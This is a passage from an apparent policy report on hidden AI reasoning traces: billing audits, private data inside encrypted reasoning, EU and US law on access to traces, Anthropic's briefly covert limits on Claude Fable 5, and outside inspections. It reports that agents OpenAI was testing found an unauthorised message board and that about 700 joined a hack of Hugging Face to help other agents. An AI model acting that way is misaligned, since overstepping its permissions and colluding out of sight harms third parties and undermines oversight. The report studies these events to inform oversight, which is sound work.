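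Both audits, CoIn and PALACE, rely on material from the provider being audited. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a dishonest provider could overstate token counts without being caught. In the most permissive case, it could pass CoIn with counts inflated by 1,469% on average, which would turn a $100 charge for reasoning into $1,569. CoIn checks whether text is relevant to the answer but can't tell whether the model wrote that text while producing the answer. PALACE learns from data the provider supplies, so a provider that tampered with the data could raise PALACE's estimates for requests of its choosing by 247% on average.

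Hoque and colleagues suggest stronger checks, such as having secure hardware count the tokens or a third party rerun the request, but they haven't built them. Hardware that only counted tokens could still certify padded reasoning, so it would also have to confirm that the model produced the text.

None of these papers reports that a provider has adopted CoIn or PALACE. Hoque and colleagues write that, as of May 2026, commercial services gave users no direct way to verify hidden reasoning.

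### Has anyone overcharged?

The evidence of actual overcharging comes from companies that resell access to models, and it involves text that customers can see. For *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) held the same 25-turn conversation with GPT-4o through OpenAI's own API and through ten resellers. They used each company's published prices and reported usage to calculate what it should have charged. OpenAI and eight of the resellers charged the expected amount. One reseller charged 7.6% too much, and another charged $11.09 instead of $6.81, which is 62.8% too much. The researchers could also count the tokens themselves, which nobody outside the provider can do with hidden reasoning.

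A reseller could also inflate a bill while counting every token correctly, by secretly telling the model to write more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, test for this by asking a question, then asking it again with an added instruction that normally makes the answer longer. If the service is already lengthening its answers, the instruction makes much less difference. Seven of the 15 services they tested, all resellers of OpenAI's models, showed this suspicious pattern.

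Chen and colleagues say this isn't conclusive, and their detailed results give another reason for doubt. All seven services were selling GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models, while the four selling GPT-4o mini all passed. The researchers had developed the test on open-weight models, so the newer GPT models may just respond less to the added instruction. The main results don't include a test of OpenAI's own API, which would have helped to settle this.

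None of this work found a leading provider overstating the amount of its hidden reasoning. That is only mildly reassuring, since outsiders have no reliable way to check. But a large provider that falsified its counts would take a serious legal and commercial risk, and any employee who knew could expose it.

Customers can also lose money without anyone cheating, when a model does reasoning that doesn't improve the answer. The Claude Code fault in spring 2026 probably made people's usage limits run out faster even though Anthropic counted the tokens correctly. Developers can look for this waste by running the same jobs at a lower effort setting and comparing the answers and the cost.

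### How private data gets into the reasoning

Anything a model can read may end up in its reasoning. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why an app can't connect to its database. The agent opens a settings file, finds the password and copies it into its reasoning to compare it with another password. In its answer, it reports only that the two don't match. The encrypted reasoning block now contains a copy of the password, although the answer doesn't include it.

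Personal details get into reasoning the same way, for example when a model restates a customer's complaint or works through a medical record that a tool has returned. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reported 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials in encrypted blocks that developers had published. It also reported that some of the personal data came from the model's memory rather than the user's input. A user who avoids typing private information into a conversation could still have some in the model's reasoning.

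Developers often publish conversation logs, perhaps to report a bug or show how an agent solved a problem. A careful developer would first search the log for the password. The search would find the copy from the settings file but miss the one in the encrypted block, where it is part of a long run of meaningless characters. Even a developer who knew it was there couldn't remove it, because the server rejects altered blocks. With DeepSeek's readable traces, the developer could find and delete the password, but anyone who got the log before then could read it.

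### Removing a secret

Anthropic instructs developers to remove every reasoning block after the first place a secret appears. If an agent found the password in turn four of a ten-turn job, the developer can keep the reasoning from the first three turns and anything the agent wrote in turn four before opening the file. The developer has to remove the rest. Most of it may never mention the password, but the developer can't tell which blocks do.

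If the developer deletes the password from an earlier message, the API's prefix check can cause later blocks to be dropped from the next request, but those blocks remain in the saved log until the developer deletes them. An encrypted compaction item may also contain the password.

A developer who has published a password should also change it, because someone may already have copied the log. A patient can't do the same with a diagnosis. If a patient uses a legal right of erasure, the company may have to delete all the reasoning from any conversation that involved them, because it can't search its encrypted blocks for their name.

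Anthropic's rule tying reasoning blocks to an account makes published logs less dangerous, but it doesn't cover Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1. The safest course is to remove all encrypted blocks from any Claude model's log before publishing it, since they are no use to a human reader anyway.

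## Does the law give anyone a right to see, keep or delete AI reasoning?

No law in the European Union or the United States expressly gives anyone a right to a raw reasoning trace. In both places, a person refused a bank loan can demand the reasons, but the bank can give them without handing over the trace. EU data protection law may entitle people to see the parts of a trace that are about them, though no court appears to have ruled on this.

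Suppose Lena applies to a bank in Vienna for a €15,000 loan. The bank's software sends her application and six months of bank statements to a reasoning model through a provider's API. Her salary stopped in March, so the model writes in its reasoning that she has probably lost her job. She was actually on parental leave and is now back at work. The model recommends refusal, the software automatically rejects her application, and she gets a letter that mentions "insufficient stable income". The bank is left with the answer, a short summary that omits the guess about her job, and an encrypted block. The provider has a zero-retention agreement with the bank and keeps no copy.

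### Reasons for an automated decision in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Its examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A bank may still automate such decisions in some circumstances, for instance with the customer's explicit consent. The customer can then give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. She can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

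These rules may still apply to a bank that has an employee make the final decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains. The same reasoning probably covers a bank whose staff approve almost everything the model recommends. How much human judgement is enough to avoid the rules is still debatable.

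The leading case on "meaningful information" began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. The Viennese court's expert thought she needed much more, including the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a year of scores from the same formula for comparison.

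In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company had to make clear which of her data it had used, however complicated the process was. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

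On this approach, the raw trace would be a poor answer to Lena's request, because several thousand words of false starts and rechecking come close to the step-by-step description that the Court rejected. The bank should tell her that the model relied on her salary payments, that it treated the gap in March as a sign of lost income, and whether she would have got the loan without the gap. The bank can test that last point by running the application again with the gap filled in. It should do this several times, because a model may answer differently each time.

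The word "actually" is hard to apply to a language model. The bank's summary leaves out the guess about Lena's job, and even a full trace can omit things that influenced the answer. If the bank asked the model afterwards to explain the refusal, the explanation might be clear and plausible but still wrong. The ruling concerned a conventional credit score, and no court appears to have decided how a company should establish what a language model actually did.

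Dun & Bradstreet also argued that trade secrets limited what it had to reveal. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that, as a general rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. So if Lena's bank or its provider calls the reasoning a trade secret, the authority or a court would still decide how much of it she may see.

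### Is the trace itself personal data?

Lena has a separate right to a copy of the personal data the bank holds about her, normally within a month. In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that this right covers data a company generates itself, such as a credit profile. A copy could help Lena more than an explanation would, because if she saw the words "probably lost her job", she would know what to correct.

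Two older rulings suggest how a court might treat the trace. In 2014, the Court held that the facts about an applicant in an immigration official's file note were the applicant's personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. In 2017, in a case brought by an exam candidate named Nowak, it held that the examiner's comments on his script were his personal data, since opinions about a person count as well as facts.

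The guess about Lena's job looks much like an examiner's comment. The model's reasoning about how the bank's lending policy treats a three-month gap in general looks more like legal analysis. Most likely, she could get the passages about her but not the rest. The Court has also held that a "copy" means a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data, and that it includes whole documents only where the person needs them to exercise their rights.

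The bank could argue that the encrypted block isn't personal data in its hands, because it can't read it. The Court gave that kind of argument some support in September 2025, when it held that coded data can be personal data for one organisation but not for another that can't identify the people in it. But Lena's bank knows whose application the block belongs to, and the provider that holds the key works on the bank's behalf. The GDPR requires such a supplier to help the bank answer requests as far as possible. The provider would struggle to claim that it can't decrypt the block, because its servers do so whenever a customer sends one back, but it would have a better chance if it claimed trade secrecy.

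Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can require both the bank and the provider to give it all personal data and any information it needs for its work. The authority could therefore tell the provider to decrypt Lena's block and then decide what she may see. No authority appears to have done this with a reasoning trace.

The right of access covers only the data the bank holds when Lena asks, and the GDPR doesn't oblige the bank to save a trace in case she does. If the software deleted the trace after the decision, she can still demand an explanation, but she can't get the trace.

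### Deleting, correcting and moving the data

The GDPR lets Lena demand erasure on several grounds, including that the bank no longer needs her data for the purpose it was collected for. The bank can refuse while it has a legal duty to keep the data or needs it to defend a claim, so it may well keep the file until the time for complaints has passed. After that, the bank should delete the encrypted block along with everything else, which it can do without knowing what the block contains. If the provider stores copies, the bank has to make sure they are deleted too. Lena should ask for access first, because erasure may destroy her best evidence.

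She can also have wrong facts corrected. That would add the parental leave to her record, but she would still have to contest the refusal to get it reversed.

Her right to move data to another company is narrower. It covers data that she provided and that the bank processes automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. European regulators' guidance excludes anything a company infers from that data. She could take the details on her application form to another lender, but almost certainly not the model's reasoning about them.

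### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date.

| Article | What it requires | Who owes it | When it starts for loan assessment |
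|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically | Developer of the loan system | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Instructions help the bank interpret the output and use the logs | Developer of the loan system | 2 December 2027 |
| 25 | A written agreement sets out the information and technical access the developer needs | Developer and model supplier | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The bank keeps logs under its control and tells applicants about the system | Bank | 2 December 2027 |
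| 86 | The bank explains the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Bank | 2 August 2026 on paper, but disputable |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers logs, which are automatic records of events, and does not mention reasoning. A log could record that the model received Lena's application at 10:04 and recommended refusal at 10:05 without including any of its reasoning in between. A regulator might expect more from a system whose errors show up mainly in its reasoning, but nobody has settled that.

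Under *Article 26*, an organisation using a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". Banks keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires. If a trace counts as a log, it is unclear whether a bank controls one that is stored in an encrypted block. The bank can copy or delete the file that contains the block, but it has no control over the contents.

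*Article 13* requires instructions that describe, "where applicable", a system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A developer could meet this requirement with a list of the factors behind each recommendation. Because of the words "where applicable", a developer could also say that its system has no such ability.

The bank may be the developer here as well as the user. If it built its own loan system on a general-purpose model, it would probably have to meet the duties in Articles 12 and 13 itself, and it would need help from the model's supplier. The 2026 amendment strengthened its position:

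- If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer has to provide technical documentation, explain known failures and give "targeted technical access" for testing. The original developer can avoid this by clearly stating that customers must not put its system to high-risk use.
- Anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system has to agree in writing what information and access it will give. This rule has no similar opt-out.
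- Breaking either rule can now lead to a fine.

A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to write these duties into their supply contracts. A bank could argue that it needs readable traces to check whether its system penalises parental leave. The supplier could reply that the bank can test this by changing the applications and comparing the results. The supplier is probably right about most tests, but the bank has a stronger case when it is trying to find out why one decision went wrong.

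### Does Article 86 help Lena now?

In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 86* of the Act gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly serious effect and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Lena would make her request to the bank, not to the company that runs the model. Like the GDPR, the article entitles her to an explanation but not to the trace.

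The GDPR's rules on automated decisions generally apply only when the decision is fully automated. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers cases where a person uses the model's output and then makes a real decision, as a loan officer might. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and an essay from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR.

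The start date of the right in Article 86 is not entirely clear. The amendment postponed the first three sections of Chapter III but not Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. This suggests that the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies a loan system as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that no loan system is legally high-risk yet.

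The bank could also rely on the amended Article 111. If a high-risk system is already in use when the Chapter III duties begin, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. Read literally, this means that a bank that launches its loan system before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may never owe Article 86 explanations. Public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Lena could answer that lawmakers postponed only the duties on companies, not the remedies for people. No court appears to have ruled on either argument, or on whether replacing the underlying model with a newer one is a significant design change.

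For now, Lena has a stronger case under the GDPR. If the AI Act does apply, she may not have to bring a claim alone, because A&O Shearman says consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under it since 27 July 2026.

### Can the bank take the reasoning to another provider?

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is meant to make it easier for customers to leave a cloud service. The customer gives up to two months' notice, and the old supplier then normally has 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, suppliers can't charge for the switch.

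It is unclear whether these rules cover access to an AI model. They apply to services, including cloud software, that give customers on-demand use of a shared, adjustable pool of computing resources. A model offered through an API seems to fit, since the customer rents computing by the request. But a provider might argue that it sells the model's answers, not computing resources.

If the rules apply, the bank can take its "exportable data", which means the inputs, outputs and related metadata generated by its use of the service. A trace arguably fits that description. But the definition excludes the provider's trade secrets, and a provider can also exempt data about the internal workings of its service if exporting it could expose trade secrets. Such an exemption mustn't impede or delay the switch. The bank could argue that losing months of hidden reasoning would do so, and the provider could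 reply that the messages and answers are enough to carry on.

The bank already holds its encrypted reasoning blocks, so a right to export them wouldn't help. It needs the provider to decrypt them, and the Data Act doesn't clearly require that. This hardly matters for a loan refusal, because each application is a separate job.

The rules may also change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR and the Data Act. These were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

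### The same refusal in the United States

If Lena lived in Ohio, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would entitle her to the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or at least to a notice that she could ask for them. Under the detailed rules in Regulation B, a lender can't just tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score, and the reasons it gives must be the ones it actually relied on.

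This gives Lena less than the EU ruling does. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" could be an adequate reason if the bank relied on it. Lena wouldn't learn from it that the model had mistaken leave for unemployment, or that she would otherwise have got the loan.

The federal consumer finance regulator changed Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July (PYMNTS, *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*). Financial Services Perspectives (2026) lists the three areas affected, which don't include the duty to give reasons: discrimination claims based on a policy's unequal effects, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes.

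The first of those changes could still make traces more important. The regulator now holds that the Act doesn't allow claims based only on unequal effects. If courts agree, an applicant who suspects discrimination will need other evidence, such as signs that the lender treated her differently because of her sex. A line in a trace about a woman of her age probably having another child would be powerful evidence of that, but a summary might well leave it out.

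Regulation B also requires lenders to keep consumer applications, and other recorded information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months. Lena's lawyer could argue that this includes the trace, because the model wrote it to evaluate her application and relied on it. The bank could argue that it used only the recommendation and never saw the reasoning. If Lena's lawyer is right, a bank breaks the rule when it leaves its traces on a provider's server to be deleted after the usual 30 days. No court appears to have decided the question.

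Other laws give Lena only limited help. If the refusal relied on a credit report, she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. Federal law also forbids unfair and deceptive practices, so a bank that invented its reasons could be breaking the law, but that doesn't give her a right to see its records. California lets residents see and delete their personal information, but it exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy law, which would include most of a loan file.

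### Getting AI records through a lawsuit

In the United States, Lena's best chance of seeing the trace would be to sue the bank. In discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other, she could ask for material that is relevant, not legally privileged and proportionate to the case. K&L Gates' *Is AI Generated Content Discoverable* (2026) reports that courts apply these ordinary rules to AI prompts and responses.

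The biggest disputes so far come from the copyright litigation by The New York Times and others against OpenAI. In May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve all its output logs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means* (2025). The order covered conversations that people had deleted or expected OpenAI to delete. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes the judge's orders as showing a growing tension between making AI systems transparent and protecting privacy. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention. Its duty to keep saving new logs ended that September.

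The court then ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld this on 5 January 2026, as the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* summarises the judge's view that users' privacy interests were weaker than those of people whose phone calls were secretly recorded, because users had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations. The judge also relied on three safeguards: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting who could see the logs. In March, the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

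Courts don't grant every request. In September 2025, the same court refused to make The New York Times hand over prompts and outputs from its internal AI tool. According to Arnold & Porter, the judge found the material irrelevant to the main copyright questions and thought that reviewing tens of thousands of entries would be too burdensome anyway. In May 2026, a judge in a different lawsuit ordered a plaintiff to produce the prompts its expert had used to analyse documents. The plaintiff objected, partly on the ground that the prompts didn't exist, and the court put the order on hold (Arnold & Porter, *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26*, 2026).

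These disputes are about prompts, outputs and conversation logs. No 2025 or 2026 ruling appears to decide whether a party must produce a hidden reasoning trace or whether an order for "output logs" includes one.

Lena would have a good argument, though. Her trace is about the decision she is challenging, and producing one trace is much less of a burden than producing 20 million logs. The bank would have to hand over its encrypted block, and her lawyers could then ask the court to make the provider decrypt it. The provider would probably object that the reasoning is a trade secret. American courts often handle such objections by limiting who may read the material, so her lawyers and an expert might see the trace, but not Lena herself.

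Once the bank expects a lawsuit, it also has to stop deleting relevant records. If its software automatically discards old reasoning to save money, the bank has to turn that off.

### What the contracts allow

The bank has no general legal right to read the reasoning it pays for, so its position depends largely on its contract. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic gave customers ownership of the model's outputs, and Google's API terms disclaimed ownership of generated content. An American appeals court held that year that a work made by AI alone can't be copyrighted, so these terms mainly assure customers that the provider won't claim the text as its own.

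Whether a hidden trace is an "output" is open to argument. Anthropic's terms described outputs as responses to the customer's inputs, and OpenAI's as what the customer receives from the service. A customer could argue that the trace is an output because the model generates it in response to the customer's input, the provider bills for it as output, and the customer receives it in encrypted form. A provider could reply that the response is the summary and the answer, and that the trace is part of how the service works. Even if the customer won, owning the trace wouldn't oblige the provider to decrypt it. No court appears to have ruled on this either.

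The restrictions were clearer. All three companies prohibited customers from reverse engineering their services or using them to develop competing models. Google's terms also prohibited attempts to extract any component of the service. A bank employee who tried to answer Lena's request by getting the model to print its hidden reasoning might break the contract, even though nobody would be training a competing model.

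A contract between the bank and its provider can't take away Lena's rights, because she never agreed to it, and it doesn't override a court order. But it can leave the bank with a legal duty it has no practical way to carry out. The bank can address this before signing by asking the provider to promise to decrypt a particular block for a court, a data protection authority or a customer with a valid request. Without that promise, plain-text notes are the bank's best protection. If the model had noted its assumption about Lena's job, the bank could have corrected it before sending the letter.

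## What should providers have to disclose, and to whom?

At a minimum, providers should have to tell users when they have deliberately weakened a model's answer. Users can't reliably discover this, and telling them doesn't reveal the model's reasoning. Outside inspectors need more, including raw reasoning traces. A few already read them, but mostly because a provider has agreed to it, and on terms that leave the provider considerable control.

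### Claude Fable 5's invisible safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document in which a developer sets out a model's abilities and risks. If a user made a risky request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead and the user would see a notice. But Anthropic also had safeguards for requests for help with building leading AI models, such as work on training software or the design of AI chips. The card originally stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", as Willison quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026).

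Fable 5 would still answer such a request, but less well. Anthropic might rewrite the prompt before the model read it, use a steering vector (a pattern of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or adjust a small set of parameters through extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

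Anthropic said it worried that other developers would use Claude to build systems as risky as its own without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic meant its safeguards to stop people who ignored its ban on using Claude to develop competing models.

Critics found the passage within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected their objections:

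- Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way.
- Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly.
- Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while weakening it for everyone else.
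- Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, feared for medical researchers whose work depends on AI.

Howard's and Neyshabur's complaints would apply just as well to an open refusal. Anthropic dealt with the secrecy and kept the restriction.

Anthropic reversed the policy in less than two days. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Keeping the safeguard invisible meant it could be narrower, which let Anthropic launch quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

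After the change, Anthropic's apps passed flagged requests to an Opus model and told the user which model had answered, according to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026). The API blocked flagged requests and gave a reason, and developers could choose to have another model answer automatically. Anthropic warned that it might wrongly flag more requests while it refined the system, so the extra openness could mean more legitimate work was blocked for some users.

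Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal altogether. Lambert added a note to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* praising the quick change, but he didn't think it had fully restored trust.

### Hiding reasoning and hiding a change

Suppose a university engineer asks Fable 5 why a training job runs no faster on 64 chips than on 32. If Anthropic hides only the reasoning, the engineer still gets the model's best attempt and can test it. But if Anthropic also weakens the answer without saying so, the engineer may spend a week on a poor suggestion, or give up on a good idea because Fable 5 couldn't make it work. Had Anthropic disclosed the change, the engineer could have asked another model instead.

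Access to the raw trace wouldn't reliably solve this. A rewritten prompt might well show up in the reasoning, but a steering vector changes numbers inside the model and needn't be mentioned there. The engineer might read several pages of mediocre work that looks sincere and learn nothing about the cause.

Anthropic's best argument for secrecy was that a notice tells people where the safeguard begins, so they can reword a blocked request until it gets through. The argument is fair, but Anthropic already accepted the same risk for cybersecurity and biology, where a bypass could do at least as much harm.

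The secrecy also affected people whose answers Anthropic never altered, because anyone who got a bad answer about AI research had a new reason to wonder whether it was deliberate. Outsiders would have found this nearly impossible to check. The safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, so someone who sent 10,000 typical requests could expect to trigger it about three times, and the results would look like ordinary bad answers. A researcher who concentrated on suspicious topics would trigger it more often, but would still need an unweakened Fable 5 for comparison.

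Anthropic disclosed the safeguard far into the card, but it didn't tell the users whose answers the safeguard had changed, even though they most needed to know.

### Who has read the raw traces

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. OpenAI then gave three outside investigators unusual access. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 agent transcripts with the raw chain of thought, which Redwood Research called "an excellent precedent". The investigators took no payment. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that, apart from exceptions marked in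 the text, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

The access revealed details missing from OpenAI's own account. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi (2026) had found OpenAI's technical report disappointing because it left most of his questions unanswered. He learned from the outside report that about 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised message board and 700 had joined the attack, often purely to help other agents. The agents' reasoning and messages revealed that motive, which a list of file downloads wouldn't have shown.

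This was still a small, brief investigation. To read all the transcripts by hand in those six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read more than 70 a day. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. The case was also easier than most because the agents were working on OpenAI's own tests, so their traces raised few of the privacy problems that traces from customers' conversations would.

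According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and try to reproduce the behaviour. It also wants them to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. Searching the training data could reveal whether an agent learned the behaviour in training, which its trace from the incident might not show.

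The system card for Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, includes findings from Britain's AISI on hacking ability, resistance to misuse, alignment and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. Summaries of the reasoning would be a poor basis for assessing the last of these. In its general description of outside testing, Anthropic says that the testing covers versions of its models with and without training against harmful behaviour, and that the results inform its launch decisions. It doesn't specify there which testers may read raw reasoning or what they may publish about it.

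Access to raw traces also makes the evaluator a target for attackers. METR treats hidden chains of thought as sensitive data and has disclosed two security incidents (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group got anything sensitive. A provider worried about distillation can reasonably ask how a small nonprofit will protect its traces, but the provider can avoid much of the risk by having investigators work on the provider's premises, as OpenAI did.

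### What METR saw at Anthropic and couldn't publish

METR's best-known work at Anthropic in 2026 was about the speed of AI research, not reasoning traces, but it shows what happens when an outsider bases a conclusion on evidence that the company won't release.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal figures on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

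Anthropic had the right to redact anything from METR's report that wasn't already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether the missing material mattered to METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

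Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR says it would like. Much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so another competent group might have read it differently. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

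None of this makes METR's finding wrong, and its access did reveal a gap between Anthropic's public statements and its private assessment. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

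The public wording wasn't false, but it dropped the doubt. A reasoning summary can mislead in the same way.

METR has also criticised Anthropic when given less information. In May, METR (2026) found that a February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. That report depended heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the reviewers didn't consider whether Anthropic was right not to publish it. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews, as Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). METR now has more access, but Anthropic has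 still been the one to grant it.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, thinks private access can't be enough. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. An accountant can certify a company's books because accountants broadly agree on how to check them, but AI evaluators don't yet have such agreement, so other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it. Her case is stronger for material that reveals behaviour, such as a selection of traces from an incident, than for details of how a company trains its models, where publication could help rivals move faster.

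### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over its mandatory technical documentation and any other information the Commission needs to check whether the provider is following the rules.

If that isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this, and can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw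 a model.

Neither article mentions reasoning. An expert who used the ordinary API would get the same summary as any customer, so the Commission would have to ask for the raw trace specifically. It would have a good argument, since a power that covers source code should also cover text the model has written, and the Act already obliges officials to protect trade secrets. The provider could reply that the Commission may ask only for what it needs, and that testing the model's answers would be enough. No published decision appears to settle the point.

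The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted with the Commission's support, does mention chains of thought. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, after release, to three things:

- the most capable version of the model on the market
- that version's chains of thought
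- the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chains of thought

The company publishes its criteria for choosing evaluators, and can be more selective about who reads the reasoning than about who uses the model. It must not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, provided they follow some basic rules. These requirements don't apply if the company shows that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. Evaluators who test a model before release should get whatever access the work requires, which may include chains of thought.

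OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, and words like "adequate" are open to interpretation. Still, a signatory that shows its raw traces to no outside evaluator would need to justify that choice, and the Commission can now ask it to do so.

The Commission can use these powers to investigate models, but a person refused a loan would have to seek the trace behind that decision through data protection law or a court. The Commission will also need people who know how to read traces. METR provides technical assistance to the Commission's AI Office while relying on AI companies for access to and free use of their models, so the same few experts may end up working with both the Commission and the companies.

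### Five ways to disclose more

The proposals differ mainly in who gets to read the reasoning. The table gives estimates of how much each proposal would help someone distil the model, and how much incentive it would give a provider to train the reasoning to look good.

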